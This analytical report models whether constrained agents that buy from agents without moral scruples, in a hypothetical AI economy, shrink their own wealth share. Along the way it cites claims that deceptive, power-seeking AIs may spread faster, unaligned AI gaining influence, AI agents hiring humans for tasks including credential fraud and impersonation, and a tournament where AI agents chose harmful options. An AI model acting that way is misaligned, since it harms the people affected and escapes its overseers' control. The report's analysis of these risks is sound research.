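# Whether buying from agents without moral constraints increases their share of the future

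## The question and where it comes from

In a hypothetical future economy, AI agents or their owners hold most of the wealth. They can profit by copying a thinking mind, setting the copy to work on a problem for an hour, and then erasing it. Most agents refuse to do this because they regard the erasure as a killing, but a few have no objection. The majority will still buy the finished work from those few, and both sides gain from every sale. The question is whether the sales also make the few grow faster than the majority, giving them a larger share of the world's wealth and population than if nobody had bought from them.

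In this report, an agent is constrained if it refuses to perform some class of profitable acts itself, however large the gain, and unconstrained if it performs those acts whenever they are profitable. An unconstrained agent lacks only this one scruple, and may be generous or devoted to the same causes as its customers. Outsourcing means paying another agent to perform an act that one will not perform oneself. The supplier must be an agent with its own money, because a tool that the buyer owns has no profits to keep.

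Buying from unconstrained agents can make constrained agents richer and still reduce their share of all wealth. Suppose the constrained agents hold 90 units of wealth and the unconstrained hold 10. Over a year, the constrained agents buy work from the unconstrained that is worth 10 to the buyers (v), costs the suppliers 4 to produce (k) and sells for 6 (p). The surplus, v − k, is 6. The suppliers take a markup, p − k, of 2, and the buyers keep the other 4, so the buyers' portion of the surplus (b) is two thirds. If both sides can reinvest their gains, the buyers now have 94 and the suppliers 12. The buyers gained twice as much as the suppliers, but the constrained share of all wealth (x) fell from 90 percent to just under 89, because the suppliers' wealth grew by a fifth and the buyers' by less than a twentieth.

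Nobody seems to have tested whether anything like this arithmetic holds in practice. The nearest evidence comes from microbes that exchange nutrients, experiments on hiring others to do wrong, investors who shun certain firms, trade between rival states, and markets in which buyers paid for an act they would not or could not perform themselves.

Parts of the arrangement already exist. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) points out that AI developers build different limits into their systems: Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains some non-negotiable constraints, while xAI's policy puts more weight on the user's control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) expects millions of specialised agents to mediate much of the economy and to hand tasks to one another. AI agents can already hire people through online marketplaces, which *From Language Models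 to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes as a way for an agent to buy physical presence or access that depends on a human identity. Some of the tasks listed there involve credential fraud and impersonation. These agents are mostly paying for things they cannot do rather than things they refuse to do, but in both cases the money goes to whoever will do the task.

### Selection and conversion

The constrained share can fall by two routes. Selection lowers it when unconstrained agents grow faster, even if every agent keeps the character it started with. Conversion lowers it when agents drop their constraint. (Both can also run the other way.)

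Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection will act on AI agents because they meet three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: the agents vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Developers reusing designs and training data, or agents imitating their predecessors, can take the place of biological reproduction. Hendrycks also predicted that AIs "willing to be deceptive, power-seeking, and immoral will propagate faster". This further claim about which variants will spread is much easier to dispute than the three conditions.

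One reason to dispute this claim is that moral constraints can be profitable. *Ethics, Bounded Rationality, and IP Sharing in IT Outsourcing*, a paper in Management Science, compares a firm that always honours its contracts with one that breaks them when that is profitable. If the parties have limited powers of calculation, the honest firm can earn more, even though the other firm could copy everything it does. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued more broadly that cooperation is itself a strong competitive strategy, and that groups under competitive pressure develop ways of punishing cheats, provided that power is roughly equal and agents remember how others behaved. It is doubtful how far this mechanism applies here, because it depends on partners having a grievance. The customers of an agent that erases minds have none, since they got exactly what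 they paid for and the harm fell on someone outside the deal.

Ao and Wu built the closest formal model of selection against a constraint. People meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. Some people are selfish, while others, the conditional cooperators, will cooperate if they expect their partner to. Each person picks an AI to act for them, either a "moral" one that cannot cheat or an unconstrained one, and each can see what the other picked. Some conditional cooperators pick the moral AI because it makes their promise to cooperate believable, but it also lets selfish partners cheat them.

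In Ao and Wu's illustration, two cooperators who meet get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperators also get an inner satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, which guides their choices but doesn't help them grow. In a population with 40 percent cooperators, the average cooperator gets about 1.3 in material terms and the average selfish player about 2.1. The cooperators' share then shrinks towards one sixth, where use of the moral AI dies out. If people may decline to deal with users of the unconstrained AI, there is an outcome in which everyone adopts the moral one and selection stops, though other outcomes still favour the selfish. In this model the cooperators fall behind because others cheat them, whereas outsourcing would have to produce the same shift through honest sales that both sides wanted.

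The classic argument for conversion is Andrei Shleifer's, quoted in *does economic competition destroy ethical behavior* (First Things, 2011). Shleifer, an economist, imagines an owner who values ethical conduct but behaves less ethically when doing so costs more or when money is short. When competitors cut their costs by adopting a shady practice, prices fall, the owner's income falls with them, and the owner adopts the practice too. Shleifer also expected conduct to improve in the long run, since competition makes societies richer and richer societies can afford to be more ethical. Such an owner was never strictly constrained, since a large enough loss changes the owner's mind. Outsourcing probably slows this kind of conversion, because a buyer who can get the product at a tolerable price has less reason to drop the rule. But the same purchases may speed up selection, so the share of agents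 who hold a constraint could shrink even if none of them abandons it.

### How wealth turns into population

Wealth could be linked to population much more tightly for minds that run on computers than it is for humans. A human family a thousand times richer than its neighbours does not have a thousand times as many children. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that anyone can copy software exactly and immediately if the hardware is available, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. A population of such minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until it reached some other limit, such as natural resources. An AI supplier could therefore spend its markup on machines, use them to run more copies of itself, and take on more orders.

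The two measures can still differ, for reasons that Shulman and Bostrom also give. Some minds may need more resources to run than others. In their hypothetical case, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. Owners can also run minds faster instead of running more of them. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human. An owner with enough machines for a thousand minds at ordinary speed could instead run ten of them a hundred times faster, which would reduce the headcount by 99 percent without changing the owner's wealth.

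Running short-lived copies, as in the opening case, makes counting even harder. An agent that runs a copy for an hour and then erases it adds one mind to the population for that hour, but permanently adds one to the number of minds that have ever existed. If constrained agents prefer a few fast, long-lived minds and unconstrained agents prefer many brief ones, the unconstrained could be a majority of the population while holding a small part of the wealth. Wealth is usually the better guide to influence over the future, so "share" means share of wealth unless headcount is specified.

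### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry that scruples are a handicap comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which states a premise that some arguments about AI safety rely on. The premise concerns unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it was meant to serve. For any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, the premise is that a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is roughly power that its holder can later put to any use. The name comes from a mathematical argument that in certain board games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then steal it.

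If the premise holds, people who begin with 99 percent of the world's resources should end with about 99 percent of the influence, because they can copy whatever the holders of the other 1 percent do to grow. An agent that wants a flourishing civilisation and an agent that wants paperclips behave alike while they gather resources and differ only when they use them.

The eleventh item in Christiano's list of ways the premise might fail is that an agent that does not care how it acquires resources could pull ahead of agents that do, unless the majority agrees to stop it. The premise relies on agents copying strategies, and a constrained agent will not copy a strategy that includes acts it has ruled out.

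A comment under the post comes closer still to the present question. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, had objected that people who neglect the long-term future might lose much of its value to unaligned AIs, even if the AIs' advantage came only once. Christiano replied that he was particularly concerned about people "giving their resources to some unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea", which would be worse than dropping out of the competition, and added that the values behind such projects would get "a natural boost". In the earlier example, where the majority holds 90 units and the minority 10, the minority's share rises to 11 percent if the majority throws away 10 units, and to 20 percent if it gives them to the minority.

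Unlike someone giving a gift, a buyer gets something back, and in the earlier example the buyer got back more than the seller gained. Christiano's remark therefore cannot settle the question, but it does identify the right variable, which is where resources go after they leave the constrained agents' hands. A sale can also recur every year, whereas Dai worried about an advantage that came only once.

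The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the assumption in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, and separated two kinds of trouble that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, and each builds only because the other does. Coordination would solve this, and although it may be hard to arrange, neither side wants it to fail. Coordination can't prevent other losses, because one side does better simply by having the values it has. Carlsmith's main example was an agent that wants only to grow and consume, and so has no interest in bargaining for restraint. Carlsmith's list of other ways to lose like this includes deontological constraints, or rules against certain acts whatever the consequences, which could put an agent at a disadvantage against a rival willing to lie, cheat and steal. The list also includes being more cautious and having to protect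 frail biological humans.

When questioned, Carlsmith granted that much depends on who the rival is, since an agent with bad aims may still have scruples. Where moral constraints are a real handicap, the remaining remedy is to restrain the competitor, which Carlsmith also finds frightening because of the power it would take.

### What paying changes

Outsourcing seems to offer a way around the handicap without anyone having to restrain anyone else. A constrained agent cannot perform the act itself, but it can buy the product from an agent that does. With the figures used earlier, an agent that refuses both to act and to buy gives up the surplus of 6. An agent that buys gives up only the markup of 2, and competition among suppliers might reduce that further.

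The objection is that the payment goes to a competitor. If the majority doesn't buy, it forgoes a gain of 4, but the unconstrained get only what the act earns them on their own account. If the majority buys, it pays them 2 above their costs, which they can put into growth. A buyer concerned with what it can afford should buy, but one concerned with its share of wealth may do better not to, depending on how the split of the surplus compares with the split of wealth.

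In Carlsmith's terms this is a mixed case. Suppliers profit from the trade, so they have no reason to join an agreement to end it. The buyers, though, face an ordinary coordination problem. Each buyer gains immediately from buying, and one buyer's purchases barely change the shares of the future, so each has reason to buy. But if they all buy, they may together end up with less influence than if none had.

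### Who has reason to mind

Suppose an agent could prevent five erasures by carrying out one. It refuses if its principle is a rule about its own conduct, but carries out the one if its aim is to minimize the total number of erasures. These two moral positions mostly lead to the same actions in daily life, but they lead to different choices about outsourcing.

An agent whose only moral aim is to avoid doing wrong itself breaks no rule by buying from agents without moral constraints. But it may lose influence over everything else it cares about, and how much that matters depends on what those other things are. If it wants a comfortable existence for itself, the purchase leaves it better off, and it need not care that someone else's wealth grew faster. If it wants a say in how people use a limited resource, such as land or the matter of other star systems, its relative wealth matters, because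 the other bidders have grown richer too.

An agent that wants fewer erasures in the world also loses that influence, and each order it places causes another erasure unless the supplier would have gone ahead anyway. The markup also enriches agents who may use the money to erase minds for their own purposes. An agent that both refuses to erase anyone and wishes that nobody did is in the most awkward position, because its rule forbids it to reduce the number of erasures by erasing one mind to save five, while its purchases raise that number.

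The suppliers' other values matter too. Markets produce what people want in proportion to what they can pay, so as wealth moves to the suppliers, the economy produces more of what they want. If they differ from their customers only in this one scruple, most of the wealth they gain will still go to ends the customers approve of, but very little of it will if the suppliers want paperclips.

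## How a trade changes the shares of two growing groups

In the opening example, the buyers gained 4 and the suppliers gained 2, yet the constrained agents' share of all wealth fell. Simple algebra shows when this happens and how fast the share changes if the trade continues for years. No published model seems to cover agents who pay others to do what they themselves refuse to do, so the arithmetic here is original except for a few cited standard results.

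The arithmetic rests on three simplifying assumptions: both groups reinvest everything they gain, a unit of wealth earns the same yearly return however much wealth already exists, and suppliers can fill any number of orders at the same unit cost. All three are false to some degree, and some matter much more than others.

### A single trade

Let W stand for all the wealth in the economy before the trade, so that the constrained agents hold xW. The trade creates a total surplus of S, and the buyers keep a portion b of it. Afterwards the constrained agents hold xW + bS out of a total of W + S, so their new share is

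(xW + bS) / (W + S)

This is an average of x and b, weighted by the old wealth and the new surplus, so the share moves from x towards b. Buying raises the constrained share only if b, the buyers' portion of the surplus, is greater than x, the share of all wealth that constrained agents already hold. If b is smaller than x, the constrained share falls.

Suppose the constrained agents hold 80 units and the unconstrained agents hold 20, and a trade creates a surplus of 10 that the two sides split evenly. The constrained agents now have 85 of the 110 units, so their share has dropped from 80 percent to 77.3. If they had started with 20 units and the unconstrained agents with 80, the same trade would have raised their share from 20 percent to 22.7. An even split always raises the smaller group's share because the same amount is a larger percentage gain for that group, here 25 percent rather than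 6.25.

A group with a large majority of all wealth therefore needs very good terms to increase its share. In the opening example, the work was worth 10 to the buyers and cost the suppliers 4, so the surplus was 6. If the buyers had held 90 percent of all wealth, they would have had to keep more than 90 percent of the surplus, which means paying less than 4.60. They paid 6 and kept two thirds of the surplus, which would have raised their share only if they had started with less than two thirds of all wealth.

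Something similar happens in models of trade between countries. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) finds that when two countries may one day fight, trade raises both their incomes but always gives the smaller country the larger gain relative to its size, so the larger country is sometimes better off refusing to trade.

The share changes by (b − x) × S / (W + S), so a trade that is small compared with the whole economy barely changes the share. In the example with 80 and 20, a surplus of 1 instead of 10 would have lowered the constrained agents' share by only 0.3 percentage points. Outsourcing can change the share much only if very many agents buy, or if the same agents keep buying for a long time.

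### Why each buyer buys anyway

Now suppose that the 80 units are split equally among 80 constrained agents, while the suppliers again hold 20. Each constrained agent can make one purchase with a surplus of 0.1, split evenly, so a buyer ends with 1.05 and the suppliers gain 0.05. The table gives one constrained agent's final share of all wealth, depending on whether it buys and whether the other 79 do.

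| | None of the others buys | All of the others buy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys | 1.049% | 0.972% |
| The agent abstains | 1.000% | 0.927% |

Buying gives the buyer a larger share in both columns, and it would also do so if only some of the others bought, because a purchase raises the buyer's wealth by 5 percent and the total by at most 0.1 percent. But if all 80 buy for this reason, each ends with 0.972 percent of the total instead of 1 percent, and together they have 77.8 percent instead of 80.

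The rule for a single trade explains why a purchase can raise the buyer's share of wealth but lower its group's. A lone buyer keeps half the surplus, far more than the 1 percent of all wealth it owns, so its share rises. Half the surplus is less than the 80 percent of wealth that the constrained agents own as a group, so the group's share falls. If only one agent buys, its share rises by 0.049 percentage points and the suppliers' share rises by 0.030. The other 79 constrained agents together lose 0.079 points because their wealth stays the same while the economy grows. The buyer has no reason to consider that loss unless it cares how much the others hold.

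If everyone buys, every constrained agent is 5 percent richer than if nobody did. An agreement to abstain would leave the group with 4 fewer units of wealth but keep its share 2.2 percentage points higher, so only agents that care about shares would have reason to sign it.

Biologists have long studied a related case in which everyone gains but one type's share still falls. Wilson's *Levels of selection* gives equations for a single population in which an altruist gives up some offspring so that another member of its group can have more. For example, in a group of 100, half of them altruists, each member might have 10 offspring if nobody helped. If each altruist gives up 1 offspring and provides 5 to somebody else, the altruists average 11.5 offspring and the selfish members 12.5. Both types have more than 10, but the altruists' share of the population falls from 50 percent to about 48. An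 altruist gives up offspring to benefit others, whereas a buyer gains from its own purchase and the other constrained agents bear the loss of share.

The incentive to buy weakens as fewer decision-makers control the purchases. Suppose some of the 80 agents form a bloc with a single purchasing policy. Since buyers keep half the surplus, the bloc gains share by buying as long as it owns less than about half of all wealth. A bloc of 52 or more would do better to abstain, even if the remaining 28 kept buying. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) similarly finds that concern with relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but less so as the number of states grows.

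### Trade that continues for years

Outsourcing would probably be ongoing, so the model now includes growth in both groups. From here on, v, k and p are yearly rates per unit of the user's wealth. Suppose the work of short-lived copies adds 3 percent a year to the return on any assets an owner applies it to (v), and running the copies costs 1 percent a year (k). Unconstrained agents do this for themselves and gain 2 percent. Constrained agents can buy the same work for 2 percent of their wealth (p) and gain 1 percent. The unconstrained agents who supply it earn a markup of 1 percent of their customers' wealth, in addition to the 2 percent they gain on their own wealth.

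Any other growth affects both groups equally, so changes in their shares depend only on the difference between their growth rates. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) makes this point about investors in a financial market. The total size of the economy doesn't affect how their relative wealth evolves, even if that size fluctuates at random within limits.

A group's share of wealth grows at the group's growth rate minus the growth rate of total wealth. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) gives a general version of this, the Fisher-Eigen equation, and points out that every group can grow exponentially while some lose share. The average growth rate also rises over time, because slower groups hold a shrinking share of the total. A group with a steady growth rate can therefore fall further behind the average every year.

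If nobody trades, the constrained agents get no extra growth from the act. The unconstrained agents gain v − k on their own wealth, which is a fraction 1 − x of the total, so all wealth grows by (1 − x)(v − k). The yearly change in the constrained share is then

−x(1 − x)(v − k)

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives an equation of the same form for two types of trader, where the quantities can be the number of traders or their capital. The factor x(1 − x) makes the decline slow when one group is very small and fastest when the two groups are the same size.

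If the constrained agents buy, their wealth grows by v − p. Total wealth grows by v − k, because every owner in the economy now has the benefit of the act and the markup is only a transfer from one group to the other. Subtracting one from the other gives a yearly change of

−x(p − k)

The value of the act, v, no longer appears in the equation. Once everyone has access to the product, the two groups differ only because one pays the other a markup. If suppliers sell at cost, the constrained group's share stops declining. The strategy-stealing assumption that Christiano described would then hold for this act, since buyers could match the suppliers' growth without doing what the suppliers do. With any markup above zero, the constrained group's share shrinks by a fixed percentage of itself every year, and nothing in the equation stops the decline.

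Comparing the two expressions gives the same rule as before. The share falls faster with trade than without it if p − k > (1 − x)(v − k), which is equivalent to b < x. The same terms can therefore be bad for a large group and good for a small one. If the markup is half the surplus, buying speeds up the decline while the constrained agents hold more than half of all wealth, and slows it once they hold less than half.

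The next table shows how many years it takes for the constrained agents' share of all wealth to fall from 90 percent to each level, with a surplus of 2 percent a year.

| | To 50% | To 10% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 110 | 220 | 340 |
| Trade, markup 0.2% | 294 | 1,099 | 2,250 |
| Trade, markup 0.5% | 118 | 439 | 900 |
| Trade, markup 1% | 59 | 220 | 450 |
| Trade, markup 2% | 29 | 110 | 225 |

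With a markup of 1 percent, trade harms the constrained agents' share mainly in the early years. At the start, they lose 0.9 of a percentage point a year if they buy and 0.18 if they abstain. After 59 years, buyers would hold half of all wealth and abstainers 73 percent. Both would hold 10 percent after 220 years. From then on buyers do better, taking 110 years longer than abstainers to fall to 1 percent, because by this stage the constrained agents are such small customers that their payments add little to the suppliers' growth, while the work they buy still adds 1 percent a year to their own.

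Trading and abstaining can also lead to equal shares but very different wealth. In year 220, when the shares are the same on both paths, the constrained agents who traded are nine times richer than if they had abstained, and so are the suppliers. An agent that cares about its absolute wealth would clearly choose trade, while one that cares about its share would be indifferent in that year and would have preferred abstention in every earlier year.

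At a markup of 0.5 percent the buyers keep three quarters of the surplus, which is less than their initial 90 percent share, so at first their share is lower with trade than without it. The two paths cross near 54 percent after about a century, and from then on their share is higher with trade. Whether the trade was a mistake therefore depends on when influence matters most. If some decision in the first few decades will settle the long-run future, a slower decline centuries later can't make up for the early loss.

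The numbers of years should not be taken as forecasts. They scale with the rates, so if the surplus were 20 percent a year and the markup 10 percent, the buyers would fall to half of all wealth in about six years instead of 59. (Ao and Wu's model gives no dates at all. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff gains share, but not how quickly.)

Selection among AI agents can be very fast when copies of successful agents replace failed ones. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. The agents answered arithmetic problems for pay, and an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced any that went bankrupt. In a market that charged agents for the length of their output, the descendants of a single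 founder grew from 5 percent of the population to an average of 93 percent after only 25 rounds. Some of that concentration would have happened by chance, since the largest family averaged 32 percent in runs where the researchers removed and copied agents at random. The agents did not trade with each other and had no moral constraints, so the experiment is evidence about how quickly profitable agents can multiply, not about outsourcing itself.

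### Suppliers who gain only by selling

So far the unconstrained agents have performed the act for themselves as well as for customers, which is the only reason the constrained agents' share falls when nobody trades. But the unconstrained agents may have no use for the product. Suppose the copies do research on a question that only the constrained agents care about. If nobody buys the research, neither group gains from the act and the share doesn't change.

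If the constrained agents do buy, their wealth again grows by v − p. Total wealth now grows by only x(v − k), because the product is of value only to the constrained agents. The yearly change in the constrained share is

x(v − k)(b − x)

This is positive when x is below b and negative when x is above it, so the share converges to b. With the same surplus of 2 percent and an even split, constrained agents who start with 90 percent of all wealth fall to 70 percent after 44 years and 60 percent after 98. Their share then approaches 50 percent without going below it. If they start with 10 percent, their share rises towards 50 percent and reaches 40 percent after about 277 years.

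The constrained share stops falling because the suppliers depend on their customers for the markup. As the suppliers' wealth increases relative to the buyers', the same markup adds proportionally less to the suppliers' wealth. The two groups grow at the same rate when the constrained share has fallen to b.

Microbes that exchange nutrients can show both patterns. *Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion* (2014) studies two strains of cells that each supply an amino acid the other lacks. When the cells don't need to exchange, the faster-growing strain gains share according to the x(1 − x) equation above, with a fitness advantage of 0.02. When the strains depend heavily on each other, each settles at half of the population despite that advantage. In the more general model of *Paradoxes in Leaky Microbial Trade* (2016), the proportions of two trading cell types keep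 shifting until both grow equally fast or one dies out.

Real suppliers would probably be somewhere in between, with some use for the act on their own account but less than their customers have. Let a be the yearly gain that unconstrained agents get from performing the act for themselves. If a is smaller than the buyers' gain, v − p, the constrained share settles at

(v − p − a) / (v − k − a)

and otherwise it declines towards zero. With a surplus of 2 percent and a markup of 1 percent, suppliers who gain nothing from their own use leave the buyers with half of all wealth in the long run. If the suppliers gain 0.5 percent from their own use, the buyers end with a third. If they gain 1 percent or more, the buyers' share has no floor.

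In all these cases, buying instead of abstaining adds x(v − k)(b − x) to the yearly change in x at any given share, whatever the suppliers gain from their own use. That own use determines how the share would change if nobody traded, but whether buying improves or worsens the change again depends only on whether b is larger than x.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The rule for a single trade follows almost entirely from accounting. It requires a positive surplus and that both sides keep what they gain. The long decline requires much more, because the same terms have to hold for decades or centuries.

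The argument above assumes that the forbidden act is profitable, so that v is greater than k. But acts that most people condemn are often unprofitable. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten AI agents competed for points and could choose harmful options. The three agents that chose them least took the top three places, and the two that chose them most came last. Replacing the result of each agent's most harmful choices with its own average result from its most harmless ones would have raised the scores of nine of the ten. These agents chose harm even though it generally didn't raise their scores, so they were not unconstrained in the sense used here. But the tournament does show that a forbidden act doesn't necessarily produce a surplus. Without a surplus, there is nothing to gain from outsourcing the act, and agents that refuse it gain on those that perform it.

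The fixed markup matters most for the long-run outcome. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, estimated that when a country grows 1 percentage point faster, the prices of its exports fall by about 0.7 of a point relative to those of its imports, other things being equal. As a country accumulates capital, it produces more of its specialities, which lowers their price. Acemoglu and Ventura concluded that trade can keep the world's distribution of income stable even if production has constant returns. Suppliers of a forbidden act could also see their prices fall as they come to outnumber their customers.

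If the markup starts at 1 percent and falls in proportion to the buyers' share, that share drops from 90 percent to 50 percent in 80 years, instead of 59 with a constant markup. It takes 800 years to reach 10 percent instead of 220, and 8,900 years to reach 1 percent instead of 450. Falling prices therefore do little to protect the buyers' majority, but they may keep the buyers' share from dwindling to nothing. In practice, competition and scarcity would both affect the price, and a shortage of capacity could raise it.

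Constant returns would be a poor assumption for most of economic history. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell argues that extra machines used to lose value when there weren't enough workers to use them, so returns fell as the rich accumulated capital, which kept inequality from compounding. Trammell expects this effect to disappear once AI and robots can do all the work. If everyone then saved and earned at the same rate, the distribution of income would stabilize, but those who persistently saved more or earned more would grow richer relative to everyone else without limit. A markup is one way to earn more. Even then, constant returns might not last forever, because natural resources would eventually run short. They currently account for about 5 percent of the world's income, and Trammell thinks this could rise to 100 percent as technology approaches its limits.

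If returns fall, the constrained share may stop falling well above zero. Suppose the markup begins at 1 percent of the customers' wealth and halves every 50 years, while suppliers and buyers continue to get equal value from the act. The constrained share would still fall from 90 percent, but it would level off at about 44 percent.

Full reinvestment is just as important, because a supplier who spends the markup on pleasures gains no lasting share from it. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that if people can insure against every risk, their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run. In such an economy, a patient buyer could keep their wealth while a supplier who earns a good markup but spends heavily loses theirs.

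The equations also treat the constraint as the only difference between the groups and assume that no agent switches groups. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. In the market that charged for output, agents paid nothing for wrong answers, yet the proportion of correct answers fell from 37 percent to 10 percent, because instructions that kept the output short also made the arithmetic worse. If agents with moral constraints tend to be more patient than others, or slower to act, selection on those traits would also change the constrained share. The effect would be small at first. With a markup of 1 percent, an extra 1 percent of annual growth for the constrained agents would offset only a tenth of their loss of share while they hold 90 percent of all wealth, and half of it once they hold 50 percent.

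## What sets the price, and what buyers can do about it

How fast outsourcing erodes the constrained share depends mostly on the markup, which has been a fixed input in the arithmetic so far. In the opening example, the work is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the supplier 4, so any price in between leaves both better off. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) shows that if one buyer and one seller know each other's figures and name their prices simultaneously, any of these prices can be an equilibrium. In practice, the price depends largely on what each side could get elsewhere.

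### Spare capacity and shortage

A supplier with idle machines gains from any order priced above 4. If several suppliers have idle machines, they undercut one another until the price is close to 4 and the buyers keep nearly the whole surplus of 6. If all the machines are busy, the buyers outbid one another and the price rises towards 10.

A tiny imbalance between the numbers of buyers and sellers can determine which side gets most of the surplus. *An Approximate "Law of One Price" in Random Assignment Games* (2014) models a market in which each firm hires one worker and each pairing has a random value. If there is one more worker than there are firms, workers get almost none of the surplus in a large market. Prices seem to be essential to this result. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, studied markets without prices, such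 as school admissions. In those markets, the scarcer side has a large advantage only if everyone can choose among many partners, roughly 48 or more in a market of 1,000. Outsourcing involves money, so even small shortages could affect how buyers and sellers divide the surplus.

Animals also give a supplier less when she has a competitor. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes an experiment with wild vervet monkeys in which one low-ranking female could provide food for her group. The others groomed her in return, but did so significantly less once a second female could provide food too.

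Constrained agents are most likely to face a shortage when they are a large majority, because the suppliers then have little wealth of their own. If the constrained share is 90 percent, suppliers must serve nine units of buyer wealth for each unit they own. Whether they can depends on how much equipment the work needs. If a supplier needs machines worth 5 percent of the wealth it serves, suppliers with 10 of the economy's 100 units could serve 200, and competition would push the price down to cost. If they need machines worth 20 percent, they can serve only 50, which is their own 10 and 40 of the buyers' 90. The buyers then bid the price up to the full value of the work.

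This kind of shortage ends by itself if the suppliers spend their profits on machines. Buyers gain nothing while they pay full value, so with the surplus of 2 percent a year used earlier, the suppliers' wealth would grow by 10 percent a year relative to the buyers' wealth. After about eight years, the constrained share would have fallen from 90 percent to 80. The suppliers would then own enough machines to serve everyone, so the price would fall to cost and the constrained share would stop falling.

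Suppliers who can borrow end the shortage sooner, but constrained agents own most of the wealth, so they are most of the potential lenders. They could lend if their rules cover only their own acts, but if they also refuse to help others perform the act, their refusal to lend would help keep the price high.

### Bargaining between two parties

When there is only one buyer and one supplier, the buyer cannot threaten to go to a rival. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposes that two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers will choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. If a good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the supplier 4, then at a price of 6 the buyer gains 4 and the supplier 2, so the product is 8. At a price of 7, each gains 3 and the product is 9, the highest possible. If the parties can pay each other in money, Nash's solution gives them equal profits.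 A group that holds more than half of all wealth would therefore lose share by trading on these terms.

The more patient side can get a larger share of the surplus. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews models in which the two sides take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. Equally patient bargainers who can reply quickly split the surplus evenly. If the supplier discounts the future at twice the buyer's rate, the buyer gets two thirds, which gives the price of 6 in the opening example. A supplier that could reinvest its income at a very high return loses more from delay, so its fast growth might weaken its bargaining position.

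In these models, an alternative changes the price only if it is better for the buyer than the deal bargaining would otherwise produce. Suppose the buyer could get the same result by a permitted method that costs 8. Leaving would give the buyer a gain of 2 instead of 3, so the supplier can ignore a threat to leave and the price stays at 7. If the permitted method costs 5, the supplier must lower the price to 5 or lose the order. Binmore and colleagues warn that this result depends on the bargaining procedure. If a bargainer can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, ultimatums may become credible and several outcomes are possible.

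### Permitted substitutes

A permitted substitute therefore caps the price at its cost, even if nobody uses it. In the earlier model of continuing trade, the work costs suppliers 1 percent of the user's wealth a year and sells for 2 percent. A substitute that cost 1.2 percent would reduce the markup from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and the constrained share would then decline a fifth as fast.

Buyers can do better still by actually using the substitute. If suppliers also charge 1.2 percent, the buyer pays the same either way, but money spent on the substitute covers its production costs instead of giving the suppliers a profit. If the constrained agents' share is 90 percent, buying from the suppliers would reduce it by 0.18 percentage points a year, compared with 0.018 for using the substitute. An agent that cares even slightly about its group's share, or about how often others perform the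 act, should choose the substitute.

This works only if producers can make more of the substitute. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) analyses a market with a cleaner and a dirtier version of the same product. If the supply of the cleaner version is fixed, someone who buys more of it raises its price and pushes another customer towards the dirtier version.

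The Catholic Church forbade charging interest on loans, but some medieval lenders could substitute contracts that disguised the interest or made the lender share some of the risk. These contracts were expensive to write and enforce, and they suited international trade better than domestic industry. Koyama (2010) argues in *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'* that the ban acted as a barrier to entry, which allowed secular rulers, the Church and a small number of merchant-bankers to earn monopoly profits. But other forces also affected the price of credit. Koyama cites commercial interest rates in the Italian city states, which fell from 20–25 percent in the twelfth and early thirteenth centuries to 7–15 percent between 1250 and 1350, even though the Church was tightening the ban.

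### New suppliers and converts

High markups attract new suppliers. Adam Smith thought that opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their profession, and that their pay would soon fall if the prejudice faded and more people applied. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) found a similar premium in Switzerland by comparing wages in various industries with people's ratings of how immoral those industries were. Wages were 7 to 15 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on the industries and raters used.

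Since those industries may differ in other ways, Schneider and colleagues also set up labour markets in the laboratory. Workers competed to give written advice to a client. The job had two versions, identical except that one required dishonest advice that would cost the client money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. Wages were persistently higher for the dishonest job, and people who had been more willing to lie in an earlier game were hired for it more often. In a second experiment the number of jobs was fixed, so refusing one could not reduce the number of people doing harm, and workers who took one could pay to reduce its harm. Workers with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid these jobs.

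Many of these workers would presumably have taken the dishonest job for enough money, but strictly constrained agents would not take it at any price. New capacity therefore has to come from existing suppliers that expand, unconstrained agents that leave other lines of business, or constrained agents that drop their constraint.

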